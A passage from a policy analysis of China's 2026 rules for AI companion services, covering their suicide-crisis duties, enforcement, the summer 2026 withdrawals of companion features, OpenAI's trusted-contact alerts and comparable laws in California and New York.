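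This evidence concerns people deciding whether to approach a service, so it doesn't show how many would stop confiding in a companion they already talk to every night. Some of Sona's users welcomed the clinician's call, and one said it made her feel people were concerned about her. But the company interviewed only seven people, all of whom had agreed to talk about the call, so the interviews probably missed users who resented it.

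Koko also suggests that a short factual reply can correct exaggerated fears about crisis services. A provider could explain that it calls a contact only when a life or a large sum of money is at stake, and that it does not pass on the conversation. This works only if the explanation is true, which is another reason to keep false alarms rare.

### When the family is part of the danger

For some users, a guardian is the wrong person to contact. Angelakis and colleagues (2019) combined 68 studies and found that adults who had been physically abused as children had about two and a half times the odds of having attempted suicide as adults who had not. A disproportionate number of the young people most likely to trigger the higher level of Article 13 therefore have reason to be afraid at home.

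Koko's figures give a rough idea of how often a service would learn that a user's family is dangerous. Among flagged users who agreed that they were in a crisis, 3.2% named some form of abuse as their main trouble. The share with a dangerous family could be lower, because the abuser was not always a relative, or higher, because people made suicidal by abuse may have chosen "suicidal ideation" from the list instead. Even if the share were 1%, a large app would regularly encounter such cases.

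The adolescents in King's trial chose their own supporters and did not have to rely on a parent, which suggests a sensible precaution. A Chinese provider could ask a teenager at registration to name a second adult, such as an aunt or a teacher. Before calling anyone, it could also ask the user whether the contact is safe. The question takes seconds, and the answer matters more than a risk score. If the user says no, a trained person should decide whom to call instead.

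### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts at OpenAI

The closest parallel to the emergency contact is a feature OpenAI introduced in May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), an adult user may name one other adult, who must accept the invitation within a week. If the system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests how to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the danger is serious, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason but does not quote the chat.

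This design addresses several problems that the Measures leave open. The contact has agreed to the role, a person checks each alert, and the user hears about the alert before the contact does. But it helps only people who set it up. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) notes that the setup may be difficult for someone already in crisis. The feature also can't help until the contact accepts the invitation. The Chinese rule reaches many more people because every user must supply a contact. An hour's wait for review could also be too long, given that Sona's clinicians usually began calling within minutes.

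OpenAI already sent alerts to parents who had linked their account to a teenager's. In October 2026 Common Sense Media published a test in which 450 prompts about teenagers' safety produced two parental alerts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). OpenAI disputes the findings and defends the way it links accounts. The test does not measure how often the system missed emergencies, because not every prompt about safety calls for a message to a parent. Still, two alerts is a small number, and parents who have turned alerts on may assume nothing is wrong when they receive none.

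OpenAI's announcement gives no figures on how many contacts responded or how the users fared afterwards. Those figures would help Chinese regulators most, and Chinese providers could soon collect them on a larger scale.

### Which steps have evidence behind them

Of the steps in Article 13, encouraging users to seek help has the most direct evidence. Randomised trials have tested it online, but they measured only whether people contacted a service, not whether they survived. There is little evidence for soothing content beyond users' testimony. Article 13 does not expressly require services to ask about suicide or bring in a trained counsellor. Both steps are supported by good evidence from services staffed by people, but only by early results from AI.

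Calling a guardian or emergency contact is the most intrusive of the required steps and has the weakest direct evidence. The research that supports it is about contacts whom the patient chose and a professional prepared. The Sona case, in which nobody answered, is the closest thing to a direct test of a sudden call from a company.

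## How the rules are enforced and what companies have done

Under the Measures, providers first assess their own services and send the results to the provincial CAC office. Officials can then inspect a service, summon a company's executives, order corrections, impose fines or stop the service altogether. The changes companies are known to have made around 15 July 2026 mostly concern sexual content, children and identity checks, and they show little about how companies treat a user in crisis.

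### Safety assessments and app stores

Article 22 requires a provider to carry out a safety assessment when it launches a service or reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. In City-Yuwa's translation, the provider must also carry one out when it adds a related function, when new technology significantly changes the service, or when a risk could affect national security or the public interest. CAC offices at provincial level or above can demand an assessment at any other time.

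These triggers may not cover some older services. For example, a companion app might have launched in 2025, before the Measures applied, and have 50,000 monthly users, which is below any threshold. It arguably does not have to complete an assessment until it adds a function or an official asks for one, although the crisis duties already apply to it.

The final Article 23 requires the assessment to cover the provider's crisis response. The CAC's draft also specifically mentioned human takeover and required the provider to report on how it carried out nearly all of its operating duties.

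The Measures do not require an outside assessment or the publication of its results. The draft let provincial offices audit providers as well as inspect them, but the final text omits the audit power. An audit would have been useful for the crisis duties, because a written report can describe a procedure that nobody follows in practice. Officials may still be able to get the logs, since Article 29 requires providers to support and cooperate with inspections.

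App stores have to check that a companion app has completed its assessment and filings. If it has not, Article 25 requires them to refuse the app, attach a warning, suspend it or remove it. Losing access to a store is a serious threat to a small company that gets most of its users there. But the store checks whether an assessment exists, so an app that responds poorly to users in crisis can still pass. Companions that run in a web browser do not go through a store.

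### Summonses, fines and orders to stop

Article 29 lets officials summon a provider's legal representative or the person in charge if they find a considerable safety risk or if an incident has occurred. A summons carries no fine, but the company must then correct the problem. The draft limited this power to authorities at provincial level or above. The final version dropped that limit, so a city or district office may be able to use it too.

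Under Article 30, penalties in older laws and regulations come first. If an AI companion encouraged a 14-year-old to self-harm, officials would probably start with the regulations on protecting minors online, which already forbid content that lures children into self-harm or suicide. If a provider leaked a user's messages about suicide, the Personal Information Protection Law would allow a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. The crisis duties have no obvious equivalent in older law, so a provider that failed to contact a relative would probably face the Measures' own penalties.

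The penalties start with a warning or public criticism and a deadline for correcting the problem. Officials can also make the provider suspend new registrations. If the provider refuses to correct the problem, or the case is serious, officials order it to stop the service and may add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, which Latham & Watkins convert to about $1,500 to $15,000. The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan, or up to about $30,000, if the breach endangers life or health and has harmful consequences. Latham & Watkins describe this higher fine as optional, but it is mandatory in City-Yuwa's translation, where only the lower fine is optional.

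The draft contained no fines of its own. The five issuing bodies set the highest fines they could in the final version, but the amounts are small because a 2021 State Council notice limits what ministries can set in a departmental rule without special approval. The general limit is 100,000 yuan, rising to 200,000 yuan where a breach affects life or health and has harmful consequences.

Even the highest fine, about $30,000, is trivial for a large provider. MiniMax's companion apps, Xingye and Talkie, brought in about $68,000 a day in the first nine months of 2025, enough to cover the fine in under 11 hours. Stopping both apps for 30 days would cost about $2 million, nearly 70 times the fine, though a Chinese order might not affect Talkie, which serves users abroad.

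The power to stop a service is therefore the real deterrent, but its legal basis is open to challenge. Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, departmental rules can create only warnings, public criticism and limited fines. A provider could argue that an order to stop its service is a penalty that a higher law must authorize, and officials could answer that they are only ending a continuing danger. A company that needs the same regulator's goodwill for its other products has little reason to take this to court.

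Officials may also hesitate to cut off every user from their AI companion over a single failure to call a user's relative. Suspending new registrations would often make more sense, because it limits the company's growth without cutting off existing users.

### Zhumengdao and EchoMe

Regulators were already summoning AI companion companies before the Measures existed. In June 2025, the CAC's Shanghai office summoned the AI chat app Zhumengdao over vulgar and suggestive content that harmed minors, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026).

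About ten months later, reporters tested Zhumengdao and several other companion apps. According to Southern Metropolis Daily's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026), the apps commonly had a youth mode that users could skip with one tap, unclear AI labels and sexual dialogue. The newspaper does not say which app had which fault, so it is unclear whether the summons had a lasting effect on Zhumengdao.

The response to another of the apps, EchoMe, was quicker and harsher. On 28 May 2026 the CAC office of Yuhang, a district of Hangzhou, told the newspaper that it had seen the report and had made the company take the app down for correction. EchoMe was still unavailable on 21 July. Zhumengdao stayed open. Two days before the Measures took effect, it announced changes that included stronger protection for minors and more content review. Its users who say they are adults must now verify their identity.

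The EchoMe case shows that a local office can remove an app within weeks, without imposing a fine or waiting for the Measures. The office relied heavily on journalists to find the problem. A reporter can open an app and see a sexualised character straight away. To find out whether the app calls a relative when a user is suicidal, the reporter would have to fake a crisis, name a contact and wait, which is harder and raises ethical problems.

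### The withdrawals of summer 2026

The largest platforms withdrew their companion features before any order to do so was reported. Tencent closed Yuanbao's agents on 30 June. ByteDance and Alibaba announced that the agents on Doubao and Qwen would close on 15 July, the day the Measures took effect. That afternoon, reporters could still open the agent sections of both apps, but they could no longer create a character on Doubao, and by evening Doubao's agent tab was gone (Beijing News, *告别“赛博恋人”？*, 2026).

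Zhang Linghan, who heads the AI law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, told Southern Metropolis Daily that the platforms feared that a character built as a writing tool, for example, might acquire an emotional memory and gradually become a companion. Zhang said the companies shut off access as a precaution because there were too many user-built characters to check individually. Tian Feng, a commentator at a technology think tank, added that platforms of this size easily pass the thresholds in Article 22 and would be responsible for an unlimited number of user-built characters. Tian also said that a campaign in Shanghai had removed 14,000 unlawful agents, but the newspaper does not attribute that figure to the regulator.

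Zhu Keli, who runs an economic research institute, called the withdrawals "risk isolation" in an interview with Beijing News. Zhu thinks the companies have not given up on companionship and will move it to separate apps with their own reviewers and protections for minors. ByteDance has already done this, telling users in Doubao's closing notice that they could create new characters in Maoxiang, its companion app.

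Accounts differ on whether those users could move their data to Maoxiang. Sixth Tone reports that they had a three-month grace period to do so. Dao Insights' *Chatbot breakup* says that users could not transfer their chat memories, so moving was like starting a new relationship. The notice, as Beijing News summarises it, fits the second account better. Users could view and save their old conversations until 15 October and were invited to create new characters in Maoxiang, but the notice included no offer to move the old ones. Qwen's users lost access to their characters and past conversations as soon as the service closed.

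Other apps stayed open and began requiring users to identify themselves. When 钟 tried EVE and MoMood in August, both required adults to enter their name, identity number and an emergency contact's phone number. This is the clearest published sign that companies have acted on Article 12. Some platforms also locked minors out between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. That may help children sleep, but a teenager in despair at midnight can't use the service, so it can't detect the danger. A provider could reduce this risk by showing the 12356 number on the locked screen.

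On 14 July, MoMood asked users under 18 for a guardian's details and then offered them only two kinds of character, one for practising English and one for emotional support. It described both as "knowledge" services, but a child in trouble is likely to pick the emotional-support character, so that character's crisis response matters more than that of almost any other in the app.

Neither Southern Metropolis Daily nor Beijing News describes what any of these companies does when a user is suicidal. Yao Rong, an education professor at East China Normal University, told 钟 that adding pop-ups and a minor mode does not automatically mean a platform has done its duty, and that it must also act effectively once it finds a risk. Outsiders could judge a company's response if it published its crisis procedures, including who reviews an alert and when they call a contact, but the Measures do not require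 this.

### Whether withdrawal protects users or moves them

Closing a companion feature helps a user only if what replaces it is safer. Sixth Tone found that after the July withdrawals, operators of several other chatbots reported an influx of users from Doubao and Qwen. Earlier evidence also suggests that people still want companion apps after one closes. MiniMax's first companion app, Glow, disappeared from app stores in April 2023 because of pornographic content, and the company launched Xingye later that year. By December 2025, Xingye had millions of monthly users.

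Users who moved to an app that follows the Measures may be better protected than before. The new app has their emergency contact and must respond to a crisis, whereas Doubao's operator could have argued that much of its service fell outside Article 2. Users who moved to an app that neglects the rules are worse off. Southern Metropolis Daily rechecked one such app, Miaowu Xiaoshouji (喵呜小手机), after 15 July and found that it had added identity checks but still offered sexualised characters, including one presented as a 16-year-old girl. A company that ignores such a visible rule may well neglect its crisis duties too.

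Some users will have stayed with Doubao or Qwen and confided in the general chatbot. Tests by Liao and colleagues suggest they may get safer replies this way, because general chatbots mostly did much better than companion apps when a user was suicidal. But if the Measures don't cover the general chatbot, its provider doesn't have to hold an emergency contact or call anyone.

Other users may turn to people for support. China Daily's *Boundaries set for AI companionship* (2026) describes Zhao Jie, a 27-year-old office worker in Beijing who became so dependent on a chatbot that she felt anxious without it. She then realised she needed professional help and went back to counselling. The article does not link her decision to the Measures or to the withdrawal of a companion, but her case shows why a notice that a companion is closing should tell users where to find a counsellor.

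Demand may also move to hardware. On 30 June the robot maker UBTech launched lifelike humanoid robots for emotional companionship, priced from 119,800 to 990,000 yuan. The company told Southern Metropolis Daily that it treats the Measures as its minimum standard and sells companionship, not a boyfriend or girlfriend. Few people will buy the robots at these prices for now.

The withdrawals probably protected children from some unsuitable characters on the biggest platforms. Their effect on adults at risk of suicide depends on where those adults went, and the companies have the best data on this. ByteDance, for example, could count how many of Doubao's heaviest companion users opened a Maoxiang account, and how many of those then triggered a crisis response.

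### Official campaigns since July

Five days after the Measures took effect, the CAC publicised a four-month campaign to protect minors online. One of its targets was AI software with harmful characters that produce suggestive or vulgar content, Southern Metropolis Daily reported in *AI伴侣乱象调查续* (2026). In the second stage, inspectors were to check whether children could leave minor mode without verification and whether app stores' sections for minors contained unsuitable apps. These checks indirectly support the crisis duties, because guardian alerts don't help if a child can switch them off.

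By early September the CAC was also running the second phase of a wider campaign against misuse of AI applications, according to the news site Southcn. In November the CAC announced that platforms had removed more than 47,000 items and acted against 3,961 accounts that used AI to impersonate public figures (Xinhua, *网信部门从严查处利用AI技术假冒仿冒公众人物问题*, 2026). Published examples include fake celebrity endorsements and a false rumour that a public figure had Alzheimer's disease.

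The CAC's enforcement of another AI rule gives a better idea of what a companion provider might expect. In April 2026 regulators acted against three platforms that had failed to label AI-generated content. They used inquiries, correction orders and warnings, and punished the individuals responsible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). Personal penalties could worry managers more than a fine of 100,000 yuan on their company.

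However, a breach of the crisis duties is harder to prove than a missing label or a fake endorsement. An official has to establish what the system detected, what it should have detected and whether the response was prompt enough. The campaigns give little indication of how regulators would decide these questions.

### What a technical standard could settle

Zhang Linghan thinks the biggest difficulty with the Measures is that they do not make clear when a provider must step in. There is no numerical standard for deciding when a service is inducing addiction or when a user's emotions call for human involvement, so providers are unsure where to set their controls.

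China often leaves such details to technical standards, which came months after the 2023 rules on generative AI. The rule on labelling AI content, by contrast, took effect on the same day as its national standard, according to Singer and Sheehan. As with the 2023 rules, the standards supporting the Measures were to follow later, and they were still to come in late July 2026. Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute urged providers to test their services in official "sandboxes", according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

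The standards committee TC260 released a related document in April, a draft of ethical security guidelines for all AI applications. LexisNexis' *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026) describes principles for the whole life of an AI system. These principles are too general to specify details such as how many times a companion app should call a user's relative.

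A useful standard for Article 13 would list signs of extreme emotion, including both flat hopelessness and agitation. It would set a time limit for contacting someone and specify what to do if nobody answers. It would also need a set of test conversations, with a minimum share of crises a detector must catch and a maximum share of false alarms.

The bank would have to be large. If a detector raises no false alarms in 1,000 ordinary conversations, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, testers would need about 30,000 ordinary conversations with no false alarms.

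A standard could also settle which conversations count as emotional interaction. Hong Yanqing's test requires a conversation to meet two of three criteria: emotion recognition is active, its results affect the model's output, and the style is empathetic. The second criterion can't be met without the first, so in practice the test requires emotion recognition plus either of the other two.

The outcome therefore depends on what "emotion recognition" means. A language model can respond to sadness in a message without a separate component that labels the user's mood. If only a separate component counts, a company could avoid the rules by leaving it out, even if its character stays just as affectionate. Conversely, if a company adds a detector for suicidal messages to a general chatbot so that it answers them more gently, the chatbot would meet both criteria that involve emotion recognition, and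 this safety feature could bring it under the Measures. The standard could avoid this by disregarding detectors used only for safety. It would also need a way to decide when interaction is "continuing", which Hong's test lacks.

Even a good standard may not change much unless someone checks that companies follow it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated China's national standard for generative AI as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*. In its introduction to the translation, CSET questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release new models. That standard is also only recommended, while the labelling standard is mandatory. A crisis standard would carry more weight if it were mandatory too.

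### The laws of California and New York

California and New York also require companion services to respond to suicidal users but enforce this differently. California's SB 243 has applied since January 2026 and New York's law since November 2025. The table compares both laws, as enacted, with the Measures.

| | China | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required response to a suicidal user | Calm the user and encourage help-seeking; in an extreme situation, intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Have a protocol against suicide and self-harm content; refer the user to a crisis service | Make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm; refer the user to a crisis service |
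| Information for the public | None required on crisis response | Protocol on the operator's website; yearly figures from July 2027 | No yearly report required |
| Who can enforce the law | CAC and other authorities | Anyone injured by a breach | State attorney general |
| Money at stake under the law itself | Fine of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) | Actual damages or $1,000 per breach, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | Up to $15,000 a day |

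In California, operators must have a crisis protocol to run the service. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The reports go to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which must put the data online. Operators must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, which the Measures do not require.

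The $1,000 minimum makes it easier to sue over harm that is hard to value in money, such as distress after a chatbot failed to address a plea for help. The user still has to show that the breach caused an injury. If 10,000 users showed this, the company would owe at least $10 million.

New York gives individuals no right to sue under its companion law, so enforcement depends on the attorney general. At $15,000 a day, the total penalty exceeds the highest fine in the Measures on the third day. Both New York and China rely on officials to enforce their rules, but New York's attorney general has to go to court and cannot review every operator's safety assessment each year.

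### Lawsuits and supervision

Singer and Sheehan suggest that liability may work best for ongoing harm to individuals, and detailed technical rules for larger-scale threats. Suicides linked to AI companions have features of both, because each death is an individual harm but one faulty update can endanger thousands of users overnight.

The case for lawsuits is that they create stronger incentives and bring out more information. A family that has lost someone has a stronger motive to investigate than an official with hundreds of reports to review. Damages can grow with the harm, while the fine under Article 30 is capped at 200,000 yuan. American courts can also make a company hand over internal records, which can be used to test the claim about flagged messages in the Raine case. Companies can still choose a response that suits their users, knowing that they will have to pay damages if it fails.

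But a lawsuit usually comes after the injury, and if it ends in a private settlement, as the Setzer case did, others learn little from it. The family also has to prove that the breach caused the harm. Fear of being sued may push companies towards the safest-looking response, such as a standard message with a hotline number, even if a conversation would have helped more.

Supervisors can act before anyone is hurt by inspecting services with no known victims, comparing companies' reports and requiring changes for every user at once. Xin Yanyan told Legal Affairs Reference that the Measures base accountability on administrative regulation, using summonses, penalties and fines. Xin also wants companies to turn the principles into code that others can audit. Officials could then run the same test conversations on every service.

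Supervision can miss violations because officials choose what to look for. Sexual content attracts their attention because it is easy to find and embarrassing to tolerate, while a company's failure to call a user's relative leaves no public trace. Strict supervision under vague rules also gives companies a reason to leave the market, as the July withdrawals suggest. Because the assessments are not public, nobody outside the government can tell whether officials are strict enough.

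China can use both supervision and lawsuits. Families there can already sue under the Civil Code, and Cui Jingzi's proposal to let them use regulators' records would make the two work together. California could also inspect operators' protocols before a death occurs. For the crisis duties, the case for putting supervision first is stronger, because a regulator can test a detector on simulated users before a real one is hurt. Lawsuits are a valuable check when supervisors overlook a failure.

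### Data that would show which approach works

Counting suicides would be the most direct test of whether a rule prevents them, but a single app has too few users for this. Suppose, for illustration, that an app has one million users and that 10 in every 100,000 would die by suicide in a year, or about 100 people. A rule that prevented one in ten of these deaths would save about ten lives, but the yearly total commonly varies by ten in either direction by chance. To detect the effect, researchers would need data from many apps over several years and a lawful way to link users to death records.

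Earlier steps are easier to measure. Providers could report how many users triggered each level of Article 13, how long a response took, how often the contact answered and how many alerts were false. They would all have to use the same definitions. California's count of referrals will be hard to interpret on its own, because a high number could mean more users in distress, a more sensitive detector or an app that shows the hotline number to any user who seems sad. It would help to divide the count by the number of users and to have clinicians check a random sample of conversations.

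Independent testers could run the same conversations, including indirect hints and refusals of help, on services in China, California and New York. Comparing the two American states would be especially useful because they require much the same referral, but only California allows private lawsuits. That comparison would fail if companies used one protocol across the United States, which many are likely to do because it is simpler.

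Within China, researchers could compare older apps just below 100,000 monthly users with those just above it, which must file an assessment. If assessments improve crisis responses, apps just above the threshold should respond markedly better than those just below. Companies that deliberately stay below the threshold would distort the result, and new apps would have to be excluded because they need an assessment at launch whatever their size. Provincial CAC offices should soon hold most of the reports needed for this comparison, and they could publish totals without identifying users.
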